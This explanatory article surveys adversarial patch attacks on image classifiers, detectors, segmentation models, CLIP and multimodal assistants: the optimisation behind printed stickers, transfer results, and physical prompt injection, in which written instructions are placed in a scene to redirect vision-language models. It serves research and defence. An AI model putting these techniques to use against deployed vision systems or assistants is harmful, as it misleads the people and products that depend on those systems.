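# Adversarial patches against whole-image classifiers and segmentation pipelines

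## What is an adversarial patch, and how do classifiers and segmentation pipelines differ?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one area of an image, whose pixels an attacker has optimised to change a model's output. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and an image classifier labelled the photograph "banana". When they laid a printed sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled the new photograph "toaster".

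### Patches and faint perturbations

The sticker hides nothing. A person who looks at the second photograph still finds the banana, and finds an odd sticker next to it. Earlier work on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has designed to make a model err, mostly concerned changes that people cannot see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for small changes that would maximise a network's prediction error, and found that a "hardly perceptible" one could make it misclassify a picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then gave a one-step recipe. Let x be the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the cost that training minimises. The attacker works out, for every pixel value, which direction raises the cost, and moves each value in that direction by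 the same tiny amount ε:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known product of this recipe, a picture of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon". In that example, ε was the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change is enough. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the score by εmn. Each input contributes very little, but the contributions add up, and a colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 inputs.

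A patch attack leaves most pixels unchanged and can give the rest any colour. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual measures of such changes, including two that distinguish a patch from a faint perturbation. The L∞ norm is the largest change at any pixel, which is small for a faint perturbation but can be as large as the pixel range allows for a patch. L₀ is the number of pixels that change, which is small for a patch. If the score is linear and the picture is mid-grey, moving every value by one 255th of the brightness range shifts the score about as far as driving 0.8% of the values to full black or white. In a picture 224 pixels square, that is a patch of roughly 20 by 20 pixels. Real networks are not linear, so this calculation illustrates the trade-off but does not predict how large a working patch must be.

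The method above produces a perturbation for one photograph, which the attacker must be able to alter. With a patch, the attacker can place a sticker in the scene before the photograph is taken, without knowing what else will be in the frame. Other attacks can also have these advantages. As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, earlier research had already found faint perturbations that work on many images, and printed adversarial pictures that still fool a classifier through a camera. Patches are distinct because they make a large change in a small area. Research on faint perturbations continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example by its closeness to a real one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) treats imperceptible attacks and patches as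 separate kinds of threat.

Attacks of either sort also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can, for example, download an open network and optimise a toaster patch against its weights. A black-box attacker can at most observe outputs, for example by submitting photographs to a phone app and reading the labels it returns. An attacker without access to the target's internals can also optimise the patch on other models and hope that it works on the target. Guesmi and colleagues call this case grey-box, whereas Brown and colleagues count it as black-box.

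The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of images on which the attacker gets the intended wrong output. If someone adds a toaster patch to 200 photographs, none of which shows a toaster, and the classifier labels 150 of them "toaster", the rate is 75%. For models that label individual pixels, the rate can be a share of pixels instead. The toaster attack is targeted because the attacker wants one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label counts as a success.

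### From pixels to one label

A whole-image classifier processes the full picture in one pass and returns one label. A standard example is ResNet, the family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The 50-layer version takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each layer computes a grid of features, each from a small window of the layer below. A feature is a number that records how strongly some pattern is present at a given place. Early features respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger structures. The grid shrinks from 112 cells on a side to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, and each of the last 49 cells holds 2,048 features.

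The network then averages each feature over the 49 cells. This step, which *Network In Network* (2013) proposed, leaves a single list of 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph and discards the record of where anything was. A last layer turns the list into 1,000 raw scores, one for each class. Such a score is a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one, in the words of *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by "comparing" each logit with the others:

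pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier has only three classes and produces logits of 5 for "banana", 3 for "lemon" and 1 for "toaster". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the classifier returns "banana". It returns only one label, however many objects are in the photograph, and every pixel can influence which label that is.

### Receptive field

Detectors and segmentation models label parts of a picture. A pattern in one corner can alter the label of an object in another only if the pattern falls within the receptive field of the output that assigns the label. The receptive field of a unit or output is the part of the input picture that can influence it. After one layer with 3 by 3 windows, a unit depends on 3 by 3 pixels, and after two such layers it depends on 5 by 5. Every further layer widens the field, and layers that shrink the grid make it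 grow much faster.

Pixels inside an output's receptive field do not all influence it equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much an output changes when each input pixel changes slightly. They found that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, because central pixels reach the output by many more paths through the layers than pixels near the edge do. In the simplest case they analyse, where n layers have equal weights and k-by-k windows, the curve has a standard deviation of √(n(k²−1)/12) pixels. With 24 layers of 3-by-3 windows, the standard deviation is 4 pixels, while the full field is 49 pixels wide. Training enlarges the effective area. The curve is an average over ordinary or random inputs, so it does not set an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve with pixels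 near the edge.

### Cut-out classification

A segment-then-classify pipeline first divides the image into objects or regions, then labels each one. The pixels it assigns to an object are that object's mask. For a banana on a table, the mask is a crescent of perhaps 3,000 pixels. Many systems use only a bounding box, the upright rectangle around the object, which here would also include a fair amount of the table.

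In the strict form, called cut-out classification, the classifier receives only the pixels of one region at a time. For the photograph with the sticker, it would run separately on the banana, the notebook and the sticker, and return three labels. Only pixels inside the banana's mask could then directly influence the banana's label. Pixels elsewhere could still influence it indirectly, by affecting where the earlier segmentation step draws the banana's outline.

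*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, the classic system that runs a separate network pass on each region. R-CNN first proposes about 2,000 rectangles by merging similar neighbouring areas of the image. It stretches each rectangle to 227 by 227 pixels, runs a network on it to obtain 4,096 features, and scores these with one linear classifier per class. Where two rectangles of the same class overlap heavily, it keeps the higher-scoring one. It outputs the remaining rectangles, each with a class and a score.

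The standard measure for such lists is mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box enough. Suppose the test pictures contain two bananas and the detector returns three "banana" boxes which, in order of confidence, are right, wrong and right. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, is 1 when the detector finds the first banana and 2/3 when it finds the second, so the average precision for bananas is 0.83. Benchmarks differ in exactly how they average. The mAP is the mean over all classes. On the PASCAL VOC 2010 benchmark, R-CNN's average precision ranged from 27.9% for chairs to 71.8% for aeroplanes, with a mean of 53.7%.

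R-CNN widened every box before cutting it out, so that the stretched picture had a 16-pixel border of surroundings. About a quarter of what the classifier received therefore came from outside the box. R-CNN used the border because it improved accuracy, beating the alternatives by 3 to 5 points of mAP in a pilot comparison. The border supplied context, which is information from outside an object that a model uses to recognise it, such as the water around a boat.

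When Girshick and colleagues adapted R-CNN to segmentation, they tried replacing everything outside a region's mask with the mean colour. Accuracy was 43.7%, against 43.0% for the full rectangle, so removing the outside pixels did not by itself reduce accuracy. But using features from both the cut-out and the rectangle raised accuracy to 47.9%, which gives designers a reason to let outside pixels in, including any that an attacker has put there.

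### Labels from a shared feature map

R-CNN was also slow because it ran the network separately for every proposal. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) reports that R-CNN took 47 seconds per image with a large network. Fast R-CNN instead runs the convolutional layers once over the whole image and uses the resulting feature map to label all regions. For each proposal, it finds the matching rectangle on the map, divides it into a grid of, for example, 7 by 7 cells, and keeps the largest value of each feature in each cell. Further layers and a softmax turn these values into probabilities for the object classes and for "background", together with corrections to the box. This reduced the time to 0.3 seconds per image, excluding the time spent generating proposals.

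*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) also takes the proposals from the same map. A small network slides over the map and, at each position, scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes for whether they contain an object. The output is again a list of boxes with classes and scores. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls the design a leading choice for high-accuracy detection.

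However, cropping the feature map does not isolate an object, because the features inside the crop already depend on pixels outside it. Ren and colleagues give the receptive field of the sliding network's window as 171 or 228 pixels, depending on the underlying network. With the larger figure, a window centred on the edge of the banana's box reaches up to 114 pixels beyond the box. Girshick describes the receptive field of a whole region as "often spanning the entire input image".

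One-pass detectors have no separate proposal step. YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), resizes the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes, with a confidence for each, and one set of probabilities for 20 classes, so the network returns 98 candidate boxes at once. In this original version, the last two layers connect every output to the whole feature map, so any pixel can influence any object's label. The designers meant this as an advantage, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) likewise attributes YOLO's contextual information to its view of the whole image.

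Redmon and colleagues report that YOLO mistook background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, and they attribute the difference to Fast R-CNN's lack of larger context. This seems to conflict with Girshick's remark about receptive fields that span the image. Both can be true if distant pixels can affect a region's label but usually have little influence, as we would expect from Luo and colleagues' bell curve.

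### Semantic segmentation

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class label, usually in one pass over the whole picture. The regions come from these labels rather than from a separate step that finds objects first, so two touching bananas come out as one area of "banana". Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, built such models from whole-image classifiers. They removed the final classification layer, converted the remaining layers so that the network kept its grid of cells, computed a score in each cell for each of 21 classes (20 kinds of object and "background"), and interpolated the scores up to the size of the picture.

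Each pixel thus has its own softmax and label, but the labels of neighbouring pixels depend on overlapping parts of the image. Each output had a receptive field 404 pixels wide in the version that Shelhamer and colleagues chose as their base, and 907 pixels wide in another version. In an image 500 pixels square, the central pixel's label can therefore depend on 65% of the image in the first version and all of it in the second.

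The usual score for segmentation is mIoU, mean intersection over union. If the true mask of a banana has 100 pixels and the model marks 120, of which 80 are right, the intersection is 80, the union is 140, and the IoU is 0.57. The benchmark pools the pixels of all test images for each class and then averages over the classes. Pixels under a patch normally count too, so a fall in mIoU alone is not enough to tell whether the patch has damaged predictions only in the area it covers or has acted as a remote patch, which changes predictions in areas it does not cover.

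Shelhamer and colleagues also tested how far their networks relied on context by blanking out parts of the pictures. The mIoU over the object classes was 84.8 on intact pictures, 81.0 with the background blanked and 19.8 with the objects blanked. A network they trained from the start without the objects' pixels still reached 37.8, using only the surroundings and the outline of the blank. On ordinary photographs, the label therefore depends mostly on the object's own pixels and a little on context. But the researchers only removed background information, and did not test how far the labels would change if someone chose the background pixels to mislead the network.

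## How does a printed patch change the label of a whole photograph?

In Brown and colleagues' tabletop demonstration, VGG16, a convolutional network, gave "banana" a probability of 97% before they added the sticker and "toaster" 99% afterwards. Under softmax, the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The banana's logit was therefore at least 3.5 above the toaster's in the first photograph and at least 4.6 below it in the second, so the sticker shifted the gap by at least about 8.

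### Pasting the patch into a picture

The attacker designs the sticker on a computer. They need a target class ŷ (here "toaster"), a classifier whose internals they can access, a collection of ordinary photographs, and an initial patch, which can be random noise.

The patch application operator, A(p, x, l, t), adds a patch p to a photograph x. It first applies a transformation t to the patch, such as shrinking it to a third of its size and rotating it by ten degrees, then pastes the result over the photograph at location l. The output is an ordinary picture that any classifier can process.

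In a workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues write the operator as a formula. Let m be a stencil, a grid with 1 at every pixel inside the patch's shape and 0 elsewhere, and let ⊙ multiply two grids cell by cell. Then:

A = t(m ⊙ p) + t(1 − m) ⊙ x

The first term is the transformed patch on an otherwise empty picture, and the second is the photograph with a hole of the same shape in the same place. The patch supplies every colour inside the hole, and the photograph supplies the rest. The stencil can have any outline, so the attacker can make a round sticker as easily as a square one.

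The attack depends on the formula being differentiable. If a colour value in the patch changes slightly, the attacker can calculate how much the pasted picture and the classifier's probabilities change.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker who optimised the patch for one photograph and one position would probably get a pattern that works only there. Brown and colleagues instead look for the patch that does best on average:

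p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here X is the collection of photographs, T is a distribution over patch sizes and rotations, L is a distribution over patch locations, and E is the average over random draws from all three. The attacker wants the pattern that gives "toaster" the highest average log-probability across those draws.

This is a form of expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues developed for objects such as a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle from different angles. Their version required the altered object to stay close to the original on average. Brown and colleagues dropped that limit and also averaged over photographs. The resulting patch is universal, meaning the attacker can use it in scenes that weren't used to design it.

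The logarithm gives more weight to cases where the patch still fails. Raising the probability of "toaster" from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to the log-probability, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds only 0.1. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the toaster's logit is 1 − Pr(ŷ), which is close to 1 for a photograph the classifier still confidently labels "banana" and close to 0 for one it already confidently labels "toaster".

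The attacker cannot compute the average over all possible placements, but can estimate it from a few at a time. One round of the optimisation goes like this:

1. Draw some photographs and, for each, a random location, size and rotation.
2. Paste the current patch into each photograph with the operator A.
3. Run the classifier and record the log-probability of "toaster" for each picture.
4. Work backwards through the network and the pasting step to find how the average log-probability would change with each colour value in the patch.
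5. Move every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the average, keep it within the range of valid colours, and start again with new draws.

With B pictures in a round and a step size η, the update is:

p ← p + η · (1/B) Σᵢ ∇ₚ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, xᵢ, lᵢ, tᵢ))

Training changes only the patch, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. A change to the patch is kept only if it helps across many placements. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method also uses a gradient, but applies it to all the pixels of one photograph. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) used 20 photographs and 5,000 passes through them to make each patch, so the computation can be modest.

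### Disguised patches

An optimised patch usually looks odd. To make it resemble a harmless picture p_orig, Brown and colleagues propose adding a constraint to the objective:

‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε

No colour value may then differ from the starting image by ε or more. A small ε disguises the patch better but leaves the optimisation less room to change it. The experiments used a slightly different method, which penalised the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the patch and a tie-dye pattern. Under an L2 penalty, a few pixels can change a great deal if most change little. The patch was also cut to the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patches kept much of their power to fool the classifiers.

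*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) starts from the photograph's own pixels. It picks a spot where the classifier is sensitive and the texture is busy, then changes the brightness there while roughly preserving colour. In a study with 28 participants, people picked out the altered picture only 4.2% of the time. Against Swin Transformer Base, a recent classifier, patches covering 14% of the picture produced the intended label on 99.4% of photographs, and patches covering 2% did so on 72.2%. Dutta and Zhang optimised each of these patches for one photograph, so unlike the toaster sticker, they are not universal.

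### Tests on five classifiers

Brown and colleagues measured their attack on five networks trained on ImageNet: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four patches:

- a single-model patch, which they optimised and tested on the same network;
- an ensemble patch, which they optimised on all five networks together and tested on each;
- a held-out-model patch, which they optimised on four networks and tested on the fifth;
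- a picture of a real toaster, as a control.

For each patch size, they digitally inserted the patch at a random location in each of 400 randomly chosen test images. With a sample of that size, a measured success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough for broad comparisons.

The optimised patches were far better at changing the label than a photograph of a real toaster at the same size. If the classifier were only detecting a toaster in the corner, the photograph would have worked as well, so the effect comes largely from the optimised pattern. Brown and colleagues attribute it to the pattern being more salient to the network than any real object, so they expected that a patch would not change how a segmentation model labels the rest of the picture.

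A patch has to be fairly large to reliably produce a chosen label from any position in the photograph when the attacker has no access to the network. Brown and colleagues contrast this with an attack that changed one pixel in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 0.1% of the area, and fooled a network on most of them. In that attack, the attacker had access to the network, optimised the pixel separately for each picture, and counted any wrong label as a success.

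Dutta and Zhang tested the original method more recently, as a baseline, on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The target label was "toaster", and the patch covered 84 by 84 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, or 14% of its area. The attack succeeded on 99.1% of photographs for ResNet-50 and 100% for VGG16. These were white-box tests on digital pictures, which are the most favourable conditions for the attacker.

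### Networks the attacker has not seen

Pintor and colleagues turned the method into a standard test. They made ten patches, each for a different target class such as "plate", "banana" or "electric guitar", and optimised them jointly on three older networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels and covers 5% of the picture. They pasted each patch into the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, randomly shifting it and rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees, and ran the resulting 50,000 pictures through 127 networks.

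The table shows their results for the three networks they used to make the patches and for three ordinary networks they did not use. The last column is the targeted success rate.

| Network | Used to make the patches? | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
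| GoogLeNet | no | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | no | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception-v3 | no | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |

On unseen networks, a patch of this size causes many errors but seldom the intended one. It still moves the target class up the ranking. For GoogLeNet, the target was among the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 classes in 48.2% of the pictures.

Training also affects how well a network resists a patch. Three versions of ResNet-50 had undergone adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures with their correct labels. These networks ranked the attackers' label first on at most 0.5% of pictures, although their accuracy still fell by 13 to 16 percentage points. The most accurate network in the detailed comparison had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and its accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 77.4%.

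Some of the lost accuracy occurs because a sticker can cover part of the object, whatever its pattern. Pintor and colleagues therefore also tested random patches. Accuracy with random patches closely tracked accuracy on clean pictures, whereas the optimised patches disrupted that relation. A determined attacker could probably achieve higher targeted success rates on unseen networks than those reported, since three small, dated networks are a weak basis for attacking newer ones.

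### Where the patch lies

Brown and colleagues averaged over locations, which hides how much the results vary by location. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) measured this variation in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*. To build their dataset, PatchMap, they moved ready-made patches from ImageNet-Patch across each photograph in steps of two pixels, which gave a grid of 112 by 112 positions. At every position they recorded the label that ResNet-50 returned and its probability. In a check on 50 photographs, steps of one pixel gave the same results, probably because ResNet-50's first layer also moves in steps of two.

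The preprint reports 50,000 photographs and ten patches. The introduction to the journal version (2025) corrects these figures to 2,000 photographs and two patches, "plate" and "electric guitar", at three sizes. Placing each patch at 12,544 positions per photograph and size produces about 150 million pictures.

Kimhi and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, and considered only photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly without a patch. At 50 by 50 pixels, the plate patch caused an error in at least one position on 84% of photographs, and the guitar patch did so on 94%. At 25 by 25 pixels the figures were 79% and 82%, and at 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the picture, they were 69% and 71%.

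Those rates assume that the attacker finds the best of 12,544 positions for each photograph. At random positions, the 50-pixel plate patch caused errors on 39% of photographs and the guitar patch on 32%. At 25 pixels, both rates fell to 19%. A sticker placed without knowing the camera's view is closer to the random case.

Results for the smallest patches should be read cautiously. Pintor and colleagues optimised the patterns at 50 pixels, and shrinking them to 10 removes most of their detail. If a photograph is already close to the boundary between two similar dog breeds, covering one distinctive feature may change the label, whatever the patch looks like. PatchMap's best-position figures therefore measure how easily a small local change can alter a label, not how often an attacker could make the classifier output "plate" or "guitar".

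Kimhi and colleagues also tested a quicker way to find good positions. They ran a semantic segmentation model on the photograph and placed the patch where it covered the most "object" and the least "background". For the 50-pixel plate patch on ResNet-50, this raised success from 39% at random positions to 46%. Across the six networks in the journal version, the gain with this patch was three to seven points, below the average of eight given in the text. The method works partly because the patch hides the object. The banana photograph shows that a strong enough patch does not need to hide it, and LaVAN, another attack, deliberately places small patches on the background.

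### Vision transformers

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the picture into small squares and compute each square's features partly from those of other squares. They still return one label for the whole picture, and the original attack still works on them. In Dutta and Zhang's comparison, the baseline patch covering 14% of the picture made Swin Transformer Tiny return "toaster" on 99.8% of photographs and Swin Transformer Base on 97.9%.

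Location again matters a lot with smaller patches. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues trained a second network to produce patches for a chosen label. During training, they placed each patch at the spot that a separate ResNet-50 identified as most influential for the target class. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the picture, the targeted success rate at that spot was 98% on the transformer ViT-B/16 and 99% on Swin-B/16, compared with 3% and 7% at random positions.

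Doubling the patch's width raised success at random positions to 88% on ViT-B/16 but only to 20% on Swin-B/16. Some of the differences between models are hard to explain. On ViT-B/32, the small patch succeeded on 33% of photographs at the supposedly most influential spot but on 98% at the centre.

The low rates at random positions do not show that transformers resist patches in general, because Kazoom and colleagues trained their patches for one chosen spot in each photograph. Brown and colleagues' objective instead averages over locations so that the patch does not depend on one. Kazoom and colleagues describe their attack as black-box, but their training loss contains the probability that the attacked model gives to the target class. Reducing that loss by gradient descent would normally require the model's gradients, so their highest rates better indicate what an attacker with access to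 the model can achieve.

### CLIP-style models

CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, has no fixed list of classes. One network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, its embedding, and another does the same for text. To classify a photograph, the user supplies descriptions such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a toaster", and the model picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. CLIP still reduces the whole photograph to a single embedding, so a patch anywhere in it can affect the result.

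Kimhi and colleagues tested CLIP in the journal version of their study. The 50-pixel plate patch, placed at random positions, made CLIP mislabel 44% of photographs and ResNet-50 mislabel 39%. Pintor and colleagues had made the patch without using CLIP, so the attack on CLIP required no access to the model.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, optimised patches specifically for models of this kind. Their basic objective does not mention a class. It makes the embedding of the patched picture as unlike that of the original as possible:

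minimise E_x [ sim( f(x′), f(x) ) ]

Here f is the image network, x′ the patched picture, and sim a measure of similarity. A targeted attack instead maximises the similarity between the patched picture and a chosen text. To make the patch work on models they could not access, they optimised it on a large pool of other CLIP-style networks, at each step using mainly those that the current patch fooled least.

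Huang and colleagues compared pools of 16, 32 and 64 networks, and tested the resulting attacks on networks outside the pool. They report that a larger pool makes the attack transfer better, for patches as well as for faint perturbations. With patches, some of the improvement may come from larger patches rather than larger pools. They let the optimisation set the patch's area, with a penalty for large patches, and weakened that penalty as the pool grew, to a third of its original strength for the largest pool.

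### Multimodal assistants

A multimodal assistant is a language model that also accepts images. It answers in free text, so an attack can change a caption or an answer as well as a label. Many are available only as a service, so the attacker can't see their probabilities or gradients.

Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, attack these models using only their answers. They divide the picture into 49 squares, black out one at a time, and note how much the answer changes. They then add random noise to the most sensitive square, try many small variations of the noise, and keep moving towards those that bring the answer closer to a target text such as "Unknown". If one square is not enough, they continue with the next, up to four in total.

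On ImageNet pictures, the similarity between the answer and the target text averaged 0.76 for GPT-4V and 0.77 for Claude 3.5, both now several generations old. These averages are not success rates, and both are below the researchers' threshold of 0.8 for a successful targeted attack. On open models, answers to clean pictures already scored between about 0.4 and 0.5 by the same measure.

The squares also differ from the toaster sticker, which could be coloured freely. In most of the experiments, no colour value could change by more than 16 of its 255 steps, so the squares contain only faint noise. The number of queries is uncertain too. Ai and colleagues report 100 to 300 per picture, but the settings they list, 100 steps with 200 variations each, would need thousands for a single square.

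An attacker may not need an optimised pattern to fool a large vision–language model, because these models can read text in images. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put written instructions on objects in the scene and tested ten models on answering questions, planning and navigation. Success rates reached 98% across simulated and real settings, without access to the models or knowledge of what the user would ask. Like a patch, such a sign occupies one area and changes the output for the whole scene. But it works through the model's ability to follow text, and a person can read it and understand its purpose.

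Written words mislead CLIP-style models as well. *SCAM* (2025) reports that a misleading word next to the object in a photograph cut the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L-14 from 99.1% to 40.1%. SigLIP, a model of similar size trained with a different method, was still 87% accurate with the word present, so the weakness varies widely between broadly similar models.

### From the screen to the printer

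Apart from the tabletop demonstration and the tests with written words, all the results so far come from patches that researchers inserted into image files. A printed patch has to work after printing and photography have altered it. The printer cannot reproduce every colour on the screen, lighting changes the printed colours, and the camera adds blur, noise and perspective.

Brown and colleagues printed their patch on a standard colour printer. The result on VGG16 was strong, but VGG16 was one of the five networks they had optimised the patch on, and they report the test as a photograph and a video, without a success rate over many scenes. They advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright, which is close to the 22.5-degree limit that Pintor and colleagues used to match the original set-up. This advice illustrates that, with expectation over transformation, the attacker can rely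 on a patch only under the kinds of change that the optimisation included.

They also tested the printed patch with Demitasse, an image-recognition phone app from another company, whose network they had not seen. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture, more than it had needed on the tabletop. It also worked less well than the digital patches had on held-out networks. Brown and colleagues suggest that printing may explain the difference because, unlike earlier researchers who made adversarial glasses, they had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer can reproduce. The app's network may also have differed more from the five training networks than those differed from one another, and the test cannot separate the two causes.

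Dutta and Zhang report one of the few success rates for printed patches on ordinary classifiers. In a test described in their supplementary material, they photographed five kinds of object five times each, from varying viewpoints, and the printed patches caused a wrong label in 70% of cases on average. Their digital patches had produced one particular wrong label on more than 99% of pictures, which is harder than causing any wrong label. The tests also differed in that each digital patch was made for one photograph, while each printed patch had to work in several positions. Even so, the comparison suggests that the patches are considerably less effective when printed, although the sample is too small to measure the difference precisely.

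Researchers have since built more of these physical conditions into the optimisation. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) accounts for the measured range of colours that printing inks can produce. *PhysPatch* (2025), an attack on the multimodal models of self-driving systems, searches the road scene for places where someone could attach a patch, and adds random crops of the picture to the transformations.

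Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, attack multimodal models that process infrared images. An infrared camera records heat, so fine printed detail is of little use. They instead build the patch from a few smooth curves that a strip of material can reproduce. They average over changes in angle, brightness and sensor noise, and over random warps that imitate folds in clothing. One patch degraded the models' labels, captions and answers, and it still worked in real scenes under the conditions they tested. They had no gradients, but they could read the models' internal image embeddings, which a commercial service would not normally provide.

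Comparable evidence is still missing for most recent classifiers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tests how well realistic patches transfer to transformers, but leaves printed patches under different lighting and viewing angles to future work. It also does not establish how much of the effect a non-adversarial patch or random noise would have produced.

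## Why can a small area override the rest of the scene?

A sticker that covers a few per cent of a photograph can decide its label for three reasons. First, a whole-image classifier must return one label, so evidence for "toaster" counts against "banana". Second, the network pools evidence from the whole picture without limiting how much any one area can contribute. Third, the features in its later layers draw on most of the picture, so the sticker can also change the evidence in areas it does not cover.

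### An example with 49 cells

ResNet-50 averages its features over a 7 by 7 grid of cells and then applies its last layer. Both steps are linear, so applying the layer in each cell first and then averaging gives the same logits. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) calls a class's score in a single cell its local logit. The photograph's logit for "banana" is therefore the mean of 49 local logits.

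Suppose the banana fills 20 of the 49 cells. The "banana" score is 10 in each of those cells and 0 in the others, and the "toaster" score is 0 everywhere. The "banana" logit is then 200/49, or 4.08. If these are the only two classes, softmax gives "banana" a probability of 98.3%.

Now someone puts a patch beside the banana. It controls four cells, about as many as a square covering 3% of the picture usually touches. If the toaster's local logit is s in each of the four, the toaster wins when

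4s/49 > 200/49, that is, when s > 50.

For the toaster to reach a probability of 99%, its logit must exceed the banana's by ln 99, or 4.60, which requires a local logit of about 106 in each cell.

The banana's logit stays at 4.08 throughout. Its probability falls from 98.3% to 1% only because softmax normalizes across classes and the toaster's logit is now larger. A classifier can therefore be 99% confident in "toaster" while the evidence for the banana is intact.

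The attack also needs those large local logits, which the averaging step doesn't prevent. If the designer caps every local logit at 10, the patch can raise the toaster's logit only to 40/49, or 0.82, and the classifier still predicts banana. The attacker would then need to cover more than 20 cells beside the banana, or more than 10 on top of it, because each cell covered there also stops adding to the banana's logit.

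Real patches do produce unusually large values. When Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the picture, the wrong class tended to receive extremely large local logits. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* that universal patches usually produce deep feature vectors with very large norms, or lengths. Clipping these norms made several convolutional networks more robust to white-box patches, and Yu and colleagues report that accuracy on clean pictures remained satisfactory.

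Large local logits seem to matter little for classifying ordinary photographs. When Xiang and colleagues restricted ResNet-50's local logits to between 0 and 5 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%. Ten classes are easy to tell apart, so the same restriction might reduce accuracy more on the full set of 1,000.

### Cells that the patch does not touch

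The example understates the classifier's vulnerability because it assumes the patch leaves the other 45 cells unchanged. Suppose the patch could also add 5 to the toaster's local logit in each of those cells. The toaster's score would reach 225/49, or 4.59, enough to win even without the patch's own four cells. A cap of 10 would not prevent this.

In ResNet-50, a small patch can affect local features far from it because each feature has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a standard 224-pixel input. Xiang and colleagues checked which class had the highest local logit in each cell of the feature map, before and after an attack with a patch covering 3% of the image. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the share of cells where the top class was wrong rose from 59.9% to 84.4%. On ImageNette it rose from 15.3% to 56.4%, or about 20 more cells in a 7 by 7 grid. After the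 attack, the label for the whole image was wrong for 99.9% of the ImageNet photographs and 99.1% of the ImageNette ones.

ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, even though most cells favoured a wrong class on these photographs. This is possible because the network averages the cells' scores rather than taking a majority vote, so a class can win with high scores in a minority of cells. A patch exploits the same property.

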